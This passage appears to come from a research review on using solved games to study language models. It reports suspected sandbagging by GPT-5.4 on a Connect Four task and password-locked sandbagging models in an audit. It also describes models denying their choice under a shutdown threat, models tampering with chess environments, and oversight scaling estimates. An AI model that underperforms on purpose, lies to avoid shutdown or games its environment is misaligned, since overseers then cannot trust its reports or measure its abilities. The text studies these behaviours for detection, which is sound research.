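Maia-3 can therefore choose the same move at two ratings while relying on different parts of its network. A similar comparison might show that a language model suspected of sandbagging processes two prompts differently even when it plays the same moves. The comparison would need a baseline from harmless prompt changes, and the difference could still come from imitation rather than sandbagging.

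### Coding agents that built Connect Four players

Weak results can also come from a lack of effort. In 2026, independent researchers found a possible case while testing whether AI agents could reproduce a past advance in AI research. They gave each agent three hours and one consumer graphics card to build a Connect Four player in the style of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. The player had to combine a neural network with tree search and learn by playing against itself.

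Four agents made eight attempts each, and the researchers entered the finished programs in a tournament with Pascal Pons's solver. Claude Opus 4.7's programs beat the solver as first player in seven of the eight attempts, so they never gave up a winning position in those games. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in two attempts, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. Three of Gemini's programs couldn't compete properly because they broke a rule about file locations.

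Some of Opus 4.7's programs earned higher tournament ratings than the solver, although no player can improve on its values. When the solver moves second, its position is lost, so it chooses the move that delays defeat longest against perfect play. It won 62 of 96 such games because its opponents made mistakes. Four of Opus 4.7's programs won at least 70, probably because they had learned through self-play to choose moves that imperfect opponents answer wrongly. A tournament rating therefore depends on the opponents and can't replace value lost as a measure.

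GPT-5.4 also stood out for stopping after an average of 0.92 hours, although the agents were instructed to use the whole three hours unless more training would not help. The researchers had seen the same behaviour in early trials and suspected that GPT-5.4 could do better. They were also concerned because the task resembles recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. A model that recognised a test of this ability might have a reason to do badly.

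They therefore ran 16 more trials with GPT-5.4. The new prompts were short, casual messages from someone who wanted a program to beat a friend at Connect Four. In half the trials, a later message told the model that this was an evaluation of its ability at recursive self-improvement. Half the trials in each group ran in an isolated test environment, and the other half ran on an ordinary desktop account filled with personal files.

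| Prompt | Trials | Average time used |
|---|---|---|
| Original, detailed instructions | 8 | 0.92 hours |
| Casual, then told it was an evaluation | 8 | 1.89 hours |
| Casual, no mention of an evaluation | 8 | 2.73 hours |

This is the order we would expect if GPT-5.4 were sandbagging. It spent the most time when the request looked least like a test, and both casual versions differed from the original by more than chance would easily explain. The message about an evaluation gives a cleaner comparison because the rest of the prompt stayed the same, but that difference (2.73 hours against 1.89) could be due to chance (p = 0.189). The isolated environment did not noticeably change the time used.

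The extra time also didn't produce clearly stronger programs. Ratings were higher on average with the casual prompts, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. If GPT-5.4 had been holding back, its programs should have improved when it stopped, although eight trials per group could easily miss a moderate improvement.

The researchers call the results consistent with sandbagging but not diagnostic of it, for several reasons. The original prompt was much longer than the casual ones, and a Claude model had helped write it, so GPT-5.4 may have responded to its wording. The researchers did not fix their hypotheses before running the comparison. They also could not see the model's full reasoning or activations, so they relied on its outside behaviour alone. Such evidence can mislead even a dedicated audit. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), whose tasks included tic-tac-toe against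 an optimal opponent, auditors without training access missed a sandbagging model.

In the casual prompts, the user also said they were going to the gym and then taking a nap, and would be back in about three hours. This gave GPT-5.4 an ordinary reason to keep working, since nobody would be there to receive the program earlier. The researchers did not give the casual prompts to Claude or Gemini. If those agents had also worked longer or built better programs with them, GPT-5.4's change would be more likely to reflect the prompts than a decision to hide its ability.

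## Testing for false advice, false explanations and bluffing

A model that can play well may still give someone bad advice. In the tic-tac-toe position used earlier to explain minimax, X can draw only by playing square 7. Suppose the model tells the person playing X that square 9 is safe. If "safe" means that X will not lose against perfect play, the claim is false, because O replies on 7 and wins.

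A statement about a position in a solved game is a *lie* if the table shows that it is false and the speaker's other behavior or internal states show that the speaker believes it is false. The table alone can't distinguish a lie from an honest mistake.

Evidence of what the model believes has to come from its other behaviour or its activations. If the model is given O's side after X plays 9 and it immediately wins by playing 7, it can evidently recognise the threat. If it always plays 7 when it is X itself, it avoids the move it recommended. A probe might also find O's threat in the activations while the model writes its advice. Even all of these results together would not necessarily rule out an innocent explanation, because a model may overlook a threat in one context and notice it in another.

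Smith and colleagues also separate deliberate, or tactical, deception from simpler kinds. A stick insect misleads predators through the shape of its body, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A tactical deceiver acts because of the effect on someone else's beliefs. One test is to change what the target believes. If a dog whines to go out when it only wants to play, and keeps whining once its owner is clearly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door.

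A researcher could try this in tic-tac-toe by telling the model that the player can look up every move in a table. A model that was deliberately misleading the player would then have less reason to call square 9 safe, but one that recommends corner squares out of habit would probably still recommend it.

### Honest and hostile chess advisers

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposed training AI systems to deliberately give good and bad advice. These systems would serve as a small-scale model of an *oracle*, a powerful AI system that can affect the world only by exchanging messages with people.

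Their design has four AI players: an advisee, an opponent of similar strength, a friendly adviser and a hostile one. The advisee gets one of the two advisers at random and knows the odds, but not which one it has. On each turn it picks a move, receives advice, and then either keeps its move or plays one the adviser suggested. This lets researchers see when the advice changes the move. The players would learn by self-play, as AlphaZero did. The opponent would train separately, so that it wouldn't learn to exploit the advisers.

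The main quantity to measure would be the lowest probability of a friendly adviser at which the advisee still benefits from listening. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a prize behind one of N doors, where only the adviser knows the right door. If a hostile adviser always names a wrong door, an advisee who follows the advice finds the prize with probability p, the chance that the adviser is friendly, while one who guesses blindly finds it with probability 1/N. With ten doors, following the advice beats guessing even if the adviser has an 89% chance of being hostile.

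Similarly, an advisee in a nearly lost chess position has little to lose by following advice. Miller and colleagues suggest tracking the advisee's estimate of its winning chances so that researchers don't mistake desperation for trust.

A hostile chess adviser has to recommend moves that look good but turn out badly several moves later, which requires knowing what looks good to the advisee. The advisee will stop listening if the moves are obvious blunders, but if the adviser recommends too many good moves to earn trust, the advisee may reach a position it can win alone. A friendly adviser has a related problem, because the best move may look strange, as correct moves in chess endgames often do.

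Researchers can't detect every kind of hostile advice from exact values. Miller and colleagues point out that two moves may both keep a draw, while one leads to an easy position and the other to a position where people often make mistakes. A hostile adviser could recommend only optimal moves, each with a value loss of 0, and still steer the player towards positions where only one move draws and it is hard to find. To detect this, researchers would have to measure how often players of the same strength make mistakes afterwards.

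### The Deception Chess games

*Deception Chess* (2023) reports a version of this test with human advisers. A weak player faced a chess program while three stronger players gave advice in a shared chat. One adviser was honest, and the other two secretly wanted the player to lose. The organiser ran only two games, each limited to three hours.

| | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Player | Rated roughly 800–900 | New to chess |
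| Advisers | Roughly 1500–1600 | Roughly 1900 on Chess.com |
| Program | Perhaps 1200–1300 | 1400 on Chess.com, probably inflated |
| Result | Player won | Player lost |
| Player's guess | Thought one of the liars was probably honest | Identified both liars |

The ratings in the two columns use different scales. Within one scale, the standard Elo formula gives the score a player can expect, counting a draw as half a win:

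expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating) / 400))

The first player was about 400 points below the program and had an expected score of about 9% (1/11) without help. The win suggests that the advice helped. But the ratings were rough guesses, nobody played control games without advisers, and the program gave away a pawn. The liars had also recommended mostly good moves early on to gain trust, and one of them said afterwards that the game ended before they could do real damage.

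The two results show that a player can win without knowing whom to trust. The first player thought there was a 70% chance that one of the liars was honest, but had concentrated on judging the moves. The second player lost despite being sure that one adviser was lying. This player didn't know there were two liars, and named the other, with 90% confidence, only after the organiser explained this.

Move 21 of the first game shows why truth and honesty need separate labels. The honest adviser recommended a queen move. One of the liars also thought it was the best move, but argued against it by making up a claim that the queen could get trapped. The player took the liar's advice. A chess engine later found that the queen really could get trapped and that the honest adviser had recommended a serious mistake. A researcher who labelled advice by its truth alone would have called the honest adviser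 deceptive and the liar honest. By the definition used here, neither of them lied, although the liar clearly intended to deceive.

Commenters disagreed about the time limit. In the second game, a liar urged the player to capture a rook, and the honest adviser insisted this was a terrible blunder. The player, worried about running out of time, captured it at once and soon had a lost position. The organiser mainly blamed the lack of time. One commenter replied that people who depend on AI advice about a problem they don't understand will also be confused and short of time, so the experiment should include both.

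Another objection was that the player could judge the advisers in hindsight. After a bad move in the first game, the player noted who had recommended it. Someone deciding whether to trust a powerful AI system may not get such feedback before it is too late. With enough time, the advisers can also play out their suggestions on the board, so the player can see who is right without judging any arguments. One commenter proposed using a single decision that weak players find unclear and strong players agree on.

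Chess endgames with at most seven pieces would suit that design. A researcher could select thousands of positions with exactly one winning move, have the advisers argue for different moves, and let the player choose once. The researcher would grade every choice against the tablebase and give the player no feedback between positions. This would provide enough trials to compare players with and without advice, which two games do not.

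### Oversight tested on a form of Nim

The players in these games had to judge advice from people who understood chess better than they did. The same problem arises in *scalable oversight*, in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) treats oversight as a contest between an overseer and a model that tries to defeat it, and gives every model a separate Elo rating for each role.

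They expected skill at any one task to depend on general ability in three stages. Below some minimum, a model can't do the task at all. Above that, skill rises in a straight line until the model has mastered the task, and then it stops rising:

skill = S + α × [ReLU(g − g₁) − ReLU(g − g₂)]

Here g is general ability, S is the lowest level of skill, α is the slope of the line, and g₁ and g₂ are the points where the rise begins and ends.

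The first test used Counting-to-21, a form of Nim. Two players take turns removing between one and four counters from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The first player can always win by taking one counter, which leaves 20, and then leaving a multiple of five after every turn. If the opponent takes k counters, the first player takes 5 − k.

Each language model wrote a program to play the game, and the programs played one another. Engels and colleagues measured the models' general ability by their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies. The results had the expected shape, with some exceptions among the weaker models. Skill levelled off once the models found the optimal strategy, because no program can improve on it.

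Counting-to-21 doesn't require lying, so this test supports only the assumed link between general ability and skill. Engels and colleagues then tested games that involve persuasion and deceit, which have no solution to check against. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one secret enemy through discussion and votes. More capable models were better in both roles, but they improved faster at detection than at deception. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a third judges. More capable models were better judges, but the debaters' ratings stayed about the same.

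They then estimated how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 points stronger than the first overseer, allowing for intermediate steps in which each model oversees a slightly stronger one. The estimated success rate was 13.5% for Mafia and 51.7% for Debate, where a judge that picked a side at random would succeed half the time. The models had been instructed to deceive, so the results show how well they can deceive, not whether they would choose to.

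### Good moves with false reasons

Nagar and Tan's tic-tac-toe model justified an optimal move with a plan that could not work. A model can do this even when only one move is correct. In the position above, it might recommend 7 because it "sets up a win along the bottom row". But O then has to take 8 or 9, the only squares left, so X cannot complete that row. A test that graded only the move would give this answer full marks.

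*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes QUEEN, a model that connects the neural network from Leela Chess Zero to a small language model and is trained to choose moves and explain them. QUEEN first learned to answer questions about the board. Then, in each of seven rounds, it explained the positions that followed three promising moves, another language model merged these explanations into one for the original position, and QUEEN trained on the result. These rounds raised its estimated rating from 1782 to 2697, close to the median of 2730 for grandmasters on Lichess.

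Bhaskar and colleagues assessed the explanations in three ways. They used playing strength as a stand-in for the accuracy of the recommended moves. They had Stockfish check the line of play each explanation predicted, and counted a move as a mistake if it lowered the expected win rate by at least ten percentage points. They also had GPT-5.6 Sol judge the prose, including a score from 1 to 5 for whether it described concepts such as forks and pins correctly. The table gives the Stockfish results for 1,000 positions from ordinary human games.

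| Model | Rating | First move sound | Whole line sound | Score for concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 2697 | 97.1% | 66.6% | 2.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 89.0% | 63.0% | 3.30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 | 86.8% | 61.5% | 3.61 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 | 73.6% | 47.1% | 2.94 |

In about 30% of positions, QUEEN's first move was sound but the line meant to justify it contained a mistake. Some of these mistakes may have come too late in the line to affect the argument. Even so, a sound move is weak evidence that the analysis behind it is sound.

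QUEEN was by far the strongest player of the four but had the lowest score for concepts. Bhaskar and colleagues think its training explains this. Stockfish filtered out bad moves in each round, but a description of a fork that wasn't there could pass through the merging step and into the next round of training. The scores need some caution because GPT-5.6 Sol judged its own explanations along with the others and gave itself the highest score, though it did have Stockfish's analysis of each position to work from.

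Some errors don't need a judge. In one published example, QUEEN wrote that Black's knight on f8 was still on its starting square. Black's knights start on b8 and g8, so the rules alone prove this false. Other claims in an explanation need different kinds of evidence:

| Claim | What can settle it |
|---|---|
| There is a knight on f8 | The exact board state |
| The knight attacks the queen | The board state and the rules |
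| This capture wins the game | A tablebase with seven pieces or fewer, otherwise an engine's estimate |
| The queen is on a useful diagonal | A person's or model's judgement |
| The model chose the move for this reason | An experiment on the model |

Researchers can use an answer key to grade each claim of the first three kinds separately. This would be more informative than a single score for the whole explanation, but a model could get every claim right and still have chosen the move for some other reason.

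Bhaskar and colleagues tested for one version of this problem, in which QUEEN copies Leela's preferred move and then makes up an explanation. In 1,000 positions with at least five good moves, QUEEN and Leela's network chose different moves 53.8% of the time. QUEEN evidently doesn't just copy, but the result doesn't show whether the reasons in its explanations determined its choices.

*Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (Parfenova, 2026) tested whether explanations contain enough information to identify the move they defend. GPT-4.1-mini chose and explained moves in 200 endgame puzzles. Parfenova removed all explicit mentions of moves from the explanations, then asked a model to work out the intended move from the position and the remaining text. GPT-4.1-mini recovered its own move in 38–40% of cases but the puzzle's solution in only 6–9%, partly because it rarely chose the correct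 move in the first place.

When Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B read the same explanations, they recovered GPT-4.1-mini's move only 6–10% of the time. GPT-4.1-mini may therefore have done well mainly because it tends to choose the same move each time it sees the same position. In a further test on 50 puzzles, Llama recovered 4.7% of the moves from the position alone and 7.3% with the edited explanation, a difference that could be due to chance. It recovered 68.0% when the moves were left in the explanation.

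In rook endgames, GPT-4.1-mini's move was correct less often when the explanation mentioned an expected theme, such as an active rook (9.2%, against 14.3% when it didn't). Explanations that mentioned a theme were easier to match to the move, though (52% against 40%).

Explanations can still influence whoever reads them. Parfenova had Qwen2.5 32B rank all the legal moves in a position after reading a plausible but irrelevant explanation from a different puzzle. For two of the three styles of explanation, the model ranked the solution among its top three moves 16 to 18 percentage points less often than with no explanation.

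### Bluffing in Kuhn poker

In chess and tic-tac-toe, both players can see the whole position. But when players have hidden information, misleading the opponent can be part of perfect play. The mathematician Harold Kuhn described a very small game in which this happens in 1950.

Kuhn poker is played with a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put one chip in the pot and receive one card. The first player either bets one more chip or checks, which means not betting. After a check, the second player has the same choice. A player who faces a bet can call, by matching it, or fold and give up the pot. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

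Suppose the first player has the queen and checks, and the second player bets. The second player has either the king, which always bets, or the jack, which bets with probability b as a bluff. Both cards are equally likely. Compared with folding, calling gains three chips against the jack and loses one more chip against the king. On average, calling therefore gains

½ × b × 3 − ½ × 1

This is zero when b = 1/3. If the second player bluffs less often than that, the first player should always fold the queen. If the second player bluffs more often, the first player should always call. A perfect second player therefore bluffs with the jack exactly one third of the time, which leaves the first player nothing to exploit. The first player can bluff with the jack at any rate from zero to one third, as long as they bet with the king three times as often.

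Kuhn poker is solved in that its value is known. With perfect play, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand. But the solution consists of probabilities, so a researcher can't use it to judge a single bluff right or wrong and has to count bluffs over many hands. In 100 hands where the second player has the jack and the first player has checked, a perfect player would usually bluff between 24 and 43 times. A model that bluffs that often is playing well, and a much higher count may only mean that it plays badly.

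A bluff is not evidence that a model is dishonest, because the rules allow it and the opponent knows that any bet may be one. Bluffing doesn't require beliefs about the opponent either, since a program can bluff perfectly using a random number generator. Smith and colleagues give a poker bluff as an example of tactical deception, but they mean a player who bets to make the opponent fold. A researcher could test whether a model bluffs for that reason by telling it that the opponent always calls. A model that was trying to cause a fold should then stop bluffing, while one that bluffs at a fixed rate would continue.

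Bluffing an opponent can be good play, but that doesn't excuse a false answer to a developer, who isn't an opponent. Suppose that after a hand, a developer asks the model which card it had. If the model says the king when its prompt shows the jack, it has given a false answer despite having the correct information.

### Copying a conversation to catch a changed answer

*Lying to Win* (Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues, 2026) tests for deception with a guessing game in which false answers break the rules. A model chooses a secret object from a list of three to five, such as apple, banana, orange and pear, and must keep the same object throughout. It answers a few yes-or-no questions about the object's properties. The researchers then make one copy of the conversation for each object that still fits the answers. In each copy they ask about a different one of these objects, for example "Is your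 selected object an apple?"

An honest model should say yes in exactly one copy. If it says no in all of them, it has denied its own choice, and the researchers count the game as deceptive. In an ordinary conversation, asking one of these questions would affect the answers to the rest.

The models played the game under three conditions. In the first, the prompt gave only the rules. In the second, it added that the model would lose if it answered yes to a question that named its object. In the third, the prompt said that the model would be shut down if it lost. The table shows how often each model denied every object.

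| Model | Rules only | Rule for losing | Threat of shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 1.28% | 26.72% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0% | 0.32% | 42.00% |

The jump in the last column is too large to come from ordinary confusion about the game, because the same models almost never contradicted themselves in the other conditions. The exact percentages are less reliable, because each condition's 300 games were reorderings of only ten lists, and 120 of them used the same five planets. Qwen's rate under threat ranged from 17% for vehicles to 83% for cutlery.

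The score also combines two kinds of misconduct. The model had to write down its selected object with every answer. If it wrote "apple" and then denied that its object was an apple, it made a false statement. If it changed its written choice to "banana" before answering no, it broke the rule against switching, but its answer matched its new choice. The score is based only on the yes-or-no answers, so it doesn't separate these cases, although the written choices could be used to do so. Smith and colleagues' concern about role-play also applies, since a model may treat a threat of shutdown as part of a story.

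Researchers could use the same method to test the claim that square 9 is safe. They could copy the conversation after the model makes the claim, let X play 9 in one copy and ask the model to reply as O. In another copy, they could ask it to choose X's move. The copies share a history, so a difference in the earlier prompt couldn't explain a contradiction. But the model might have worked out the threat only when the new question drew attention to it. A single contradiction would therefore be weaker evidence than a pattern of contradictions that appears only when the model has something to gain.

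### Wins that should be impossible

Solved games can also reveal cheating. Against a perfect opponent, a model cannot do better than the value of the starting position, which is 0 (a draw) in tic-tac-toe. A recorded tic-tac-toe win against such an opponent therefore proves that the rules were broken, for example by an illegal move that the program accepted or a change to the stored board.

The result alone doesn't show whether the model cheated or the software had a bug, but replaying the recorded moves narrows down the cause. If a move is illegal, the researcher can start the investigation at that move. If all the moves are legal, the opponent must have made a mistake, so either it wasn't a perfect player or something interfered with its moves.

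In full chess, a surprising win is only grounds for suspecting cheating, because nobody knows the result of perfect play from the starting position and even the best engines can make mistakes. Morris reported in *Sore loser* (2025) that models have tampered with chess environments to win. To prove cheating from a win alone, researchers could start the game from a drawn endgame with at most seven pieces and have the opponent play from a tablebase.

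## Whether results from games hold outside them

Few developers need to know how well a language model plays tic-tac-toe. Experiments with games are useful to them only if something carries over to models that write code, answer questions and give advice. That could be:

- a *method*, such as a way to steer a model or detect sandbagging
- a *finding* about how models work, such as the linear representation of the Othello board
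- a *skill* that a model learns by playing, such as working through cases one at a time

Methods, findings and skills could each carry over from games without the others, so each needs its own evidence. Probes could work well on large models even if those models represent nothing the way Othello-GPT does, and their success wouldn't show that practice at Othello makes a model better at mathematics.

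### Steering replies instead of moves

The tic-tac-toe steerer saw the board and adjusted 20 hand-picked features in Llama. *The Anatomy of Alignment* applied the idea to two versions of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, with two and nine billion parameters. The new steerer reads the model's own activations at one layer and can adjust any of the autoencoder's features at every token:

v = sign(Wx + b) × ReLU(|Wx + b| − τ)

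Here x is the list of activations, W and b are weights that the steerer learns, and v contains one adjustment for each feature. Each feature also has a threshold, τ, and the steerer adjusts the feature only when its value in Wx + b is above τ or below −τ. On average, the steerer adjusted 95 features per token in the smaller model and 58 in the larger one.

The training data were pairs of replies to the same prompt, rated by a reward model. The steerer learned to make the higher-rated reply more probable than the other, and a lower preference loss in the table means it did this better. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. The last column gives the share of open-ended replies that a judge model preferred to a reference reply.

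| Gemma 2 version | Preference loss | GSM8K | Replies preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion, no steering | 6.99 | 53.45% | 8.48% |
| 2 billion, steered | 2.58 | 7.05% | 0.98% |
| 2 billion, steered without style features | 3.90 | 1.97% | 2.93% |
| 9 billion, no steering | 6.09 | 75.73% | 34.71% |
| 9 billion, steered | 2.46 | 0.00% | 0.20% |
| 9 billion, steered without style features | 2.62 | 18.57% | 5.57% |

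The steerer achieved its training objective but ruined the replies, although the larger model's score on a test of general knowledge rose from 33.86% to 43.69%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of data reduced the smaller model's GSM8K score to 4.40%, so it isn't clear that steering caused that model's loss of mathematical ability. The larger model still scored 77.78% after ordinary fine-tuning, so the steerer is more likely to have caused its loss.

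The steerer had mostly learned the style of well-rated replies. The researchers sorted the features into groups, including one for style, such as punctuation and list formatting, and one for concepts like honesty and safety. Steering raised the share of active features in the style group by 155% in the smaller model and 256% in the larger one, and lowered the share in the honesty and safety group by about half. Switching off the adjustments to style features raised the loss far more per feature than switching off the adjustments to honesty and safety features.

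This could not have happened in the same way in tic-tac-toe, where a minimax program graded every move, so any move that earned the full reward was a good one. A preference score only approximates what people want from a reply, so a method that is good at raising the score can also be good at exploiting its errors. The ability to optimise a score carried over from the game, but the tic-tac-toe results did not show what would happen when the score was inaccurate.

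Sparse autoencoder features are also harder to check in language models than in games. In chess and Othello, Karvonen and colleagues could compare features with the contents of every square. In Gemma, the researchers relied on written descriptions of the features and an automated classifier, whose agreement with manual labels ranged from 0.448 to 0.764 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The features also seem to serve several functions at once. The researchers think some of the smaller model's style features are also involved in calculation, which would explain why its mathematics got even worse without them. A high coverage score in chess is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder will let researchers change one behavior of a language model without affecting others.

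### An audit of a 70-billion-parameter model

Maia-2 is a chess network that imitates players of different ratings. Probes found the relevant concepts in it at every rating, and a little retraining recovered good moves. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* tested similar ideas on Llama 3.3 70B under conditions closer to those a safety evaluator would face.

One team made five versions of the model, and a second team, the auditors, had to find out which were sandbagging. Two versions were *password-locked*, meaning they had learned to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The first team could use the password to prove that the ability was still there. The other three versions were harmless, but the first team could give any version odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors.

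The auditors first spent 160 person-hours without being allowed to train the models. They classified one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagging model and accusing all three harmless ones. With a further 80 person-hours and permission to train, they got two right, when tossing a coin would get 2.5 right on average. Their methods differed a great deal:

- *Reading transcripts and changing prompts* mostly worked in an easier practice round but failed in the real one. The locked models had learned to copy the answers of an actual weaker model, so their mistakes looked natural.
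- *Linear probes for deception* correctly gave a signal on one sandbagging model across many tests. They also gave false alarms, some of which came from the double negatives.
- *Training on a single correct answer* from the test restored the full performance of both locked models. It sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove sandbagging.
- *Training on other tests* did not reliably restore performance, because a model can sandbag on one test and not another.

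The results partly agree with those from chess. In both cases, a small amount of training brought out an ability that the model's ordinary behaviour had hidden, but the improvement alone was not enough to tell why the model had played weakly. Methods that look only at behaviour, including any test for scores below chance, also failed when the model imitated a weaker player.

Probes transferred less well. Maia-2's probes tested for facts such as whether a knight was under attack, which a program can label exactly. The auditors needed a probe for deception, and no program could label that in the models they were auditing. The chess experiments also had no equivalent of an opponent who gives harmless models misleading habits.

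After learning the answers, the researchers tried sparse autoencoders and other methods. Some looked promising, but the researchers don't treat this as strong evidence that the auditors could have won with them. The audit also covers only two sandbagging models, both trained from the same original model. A model that started sandbagging on its own might be harder to restore than a password-locked one.

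### What carries over from Othello-GPT

The best-supported finding about Othello-GPT is that it represents the board linearly, in directions that researchers can read and edit. Parts of this finding hold in large language models. For instance, linear probes could read whose turn it was from Qwen's activations, and they gave a useful but unreliable signal of deception in the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

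*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) provides evidence that such directions also affect what large models write. It examined 33 models with between one and 32 billion parameters, which researchers had trained for narrow purposes such as believing false facts about baking, giving risky financial advice or playing a word-guessing game. The method compares each model with the version before this training, using 10,000 passages of unrelated text:

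δⱼ = average of (activations after training − activations before training) at token j

The researchers computed this difference for the first few tokens, at a middle layer. When they amplified it and added it back to the trained model's activations, the model could respond to an ordinary request for a joke with baking instructions or investment tips. An AI agent given these clues was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying the details.

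These experiments have no counterpart to the more demanding part of the Othello result. Changing one square in Othello-GPT's internal board made the model predict almost exactly the legal moves of the new board, including changes several squares away. Making a model write about cakes shows that a direction has an effect, but it doesn't show that the model keeps a complete and consistent record of a situation and uses it. The "mine" and "yours" labels may also be specific to games where two players take turns under the same rules.

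The traces also suggest that narrowly trained models are unusually easy to study. The researchers suspect that overfitting causes the traces, since every training example shares the same subject. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace, though in some cases the model then learned the intended behaviour less well. An interpretability method that succeeds on a narrowly trained model may therefore be detecting a side effect of the training, and could fail on a model that learned the same behaviour along with thousands of others.

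A language model trained only on tic-tac-toe could have the same problem. None of the 33 models learned a board game by reinforcement learning, so the size of the effect in such models is unknown. Researchers could measure it by repeating an experiment with ordinary text mixed into the training. Othello-GPT is a more extreme case because it learned only Othello. All 512 of its activations are available for the game, whereas a general-purpose model has to share its activations among many subjects.

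### Does playing games improve mathematics?

The most ambitious claim is that skills transfer. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained language models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game, with no mathematics at all. Each model played both sides, wrote out its reasoning before every move, and received +1, 0 or −1 at the end of the game. The training compares this result with what the model usually gets in the same role:

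A = R − b

R is the result, b is a running average for that game and that player, and A determines how strongly the training encourages or discourages the moves. The separate averages matter because going first is an advantage in some games. Without them, the models gradually stopped writing any reasoning.

The table gives average scores on eight tests, six of them in mathematics. For comparison, the researchers also trained each model to imitate 25,000 games played by the larger model Qwen3-32B.

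| Starting model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The gains were large for the three base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, and small for the other two. Liu and colleagues believe the games taught general habits. GPT-4.1 detected case-by-case analysis in 72% of the game transcripts and 71% of the mathematics solutions late in training. These similar figures don't show that the models learned this habit from the games, since working through cases is also common in mathematics.

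In this training, the models learned from wins and losses in games against themselves rather than from exact values, so a bad move could earn a reward if the opponent didn't exploit it.

#### Weak starting scores and random rewards

A base model may score badly because it handles a test's format poorly. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that the standard chat format sharply lowered the scores of two Qwen base models, so any training that adapts a model to the format can appear to improve its reasoning.

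An untrained model's score can differ between studies. On the same six mathematics tests, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 32.4 before training in SPIRAL and 24.1 in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues, 2026). This difference of about eight points is not much smaller than SPIRAL's gain of 10.5 on those tests.

Some models improve even when the rewards are random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments in which random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a standard set of math problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2, an open model from another developer, gained little or got worse.

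One explanation is that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed 54.6% of them correctly, compared with 3.8% for Llama. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same pattern in Qwen3-8B, which is closely related to the models that gained most from SPIRAL. Memorization may not be the whole explanation, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that coin-toss rewards can also make existing abilities easier to use, including in models from other families.

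SPIRAL's results include some evidence against these explanations. Training against an opponent that moved at random did not improve reasoning, so not every reward from a game helps. Self-play also raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 6.2% to 13.3% on the 2025 test from AIME, a mathematics competition. Random rewards had given Qwen2.5-Math little benefit on that test. But the test has only 30 questions, so the rise amounts to about two more correct answers.

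In *Stratagem*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) reran SPIRAL's published code and got a less favourable result on AMC-23, another competition. The trained model scored 45% and the untrained one 50%, whereas SPIRAL had reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6%. The new result is weak evidence, because the scores move in steps of 2.5 points, which implies 40 questions and a difference of only two answers between the models. On another mathematics test, Minerva Math, the trained model in the new run scored 42.3%, about 18 points above the untrained one.

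#### Comparing games with other training

The comparison that matters most is with an equal amount of training on something else. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*, had Qwen3-32B produce worked examples and trained Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate them. The average score on 13 tests rose from 45.5 to 60.6 when the examples came from SPIRAL's three games, and to 60.8 when they came from other reasoning problems. A larger collection of games written by a language model raised it to 62.5. About 90% of the largest of these gains was therefore available without any games:

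(60.8 − 45.5) / (62.5 − 45.5) = 15.3 / 17.0 ≈ 0.9

This applies to imitation and not directly to self-play, which added another 2.4 points afterwards.

Molfetta and colleagues trained language models on records of strong search programs playing four board games, including Connect Four and a simplified Othello. The mathematics average of Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 24.1 to 36.6. It rose to 33.9 when a simple rule-based player supplied the examples instead, which suggests that good moves were not the main source of the benefit. The search records made little difference to Llama-3.1-8B, which went from 19.5 to 19.2, or to a version of Qwen3-8B that already wrote long reasoning, which went from 74.9 to 75.0.

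Other studies are more encouraging. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B the same amount of reinforcement learning on 100 game tasks, 100 mathematics problems or 100 coding problems, and tested each version on 3,100 reasoning problems of other kinds. The original model scored 56.04%, the version trained on code 58.98%, the version trained on mathematics 62.29% and the version trained on games 63.48%. The games version's lead over the mathematics version was small but probably not due to chance in the choice of problems. However, the test problems included puzzles and games, and the changes on harder mathematics and software tasks were inconclusive.

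The benefit has also appeared outside Qwen models. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on puzzles and no mathematics, and the model then solved more of the hard mathematics problems when given many attempts. By contrast, *When Domains Interact* (2026) found that puzzle and logic skills were largely specific to their own domain.

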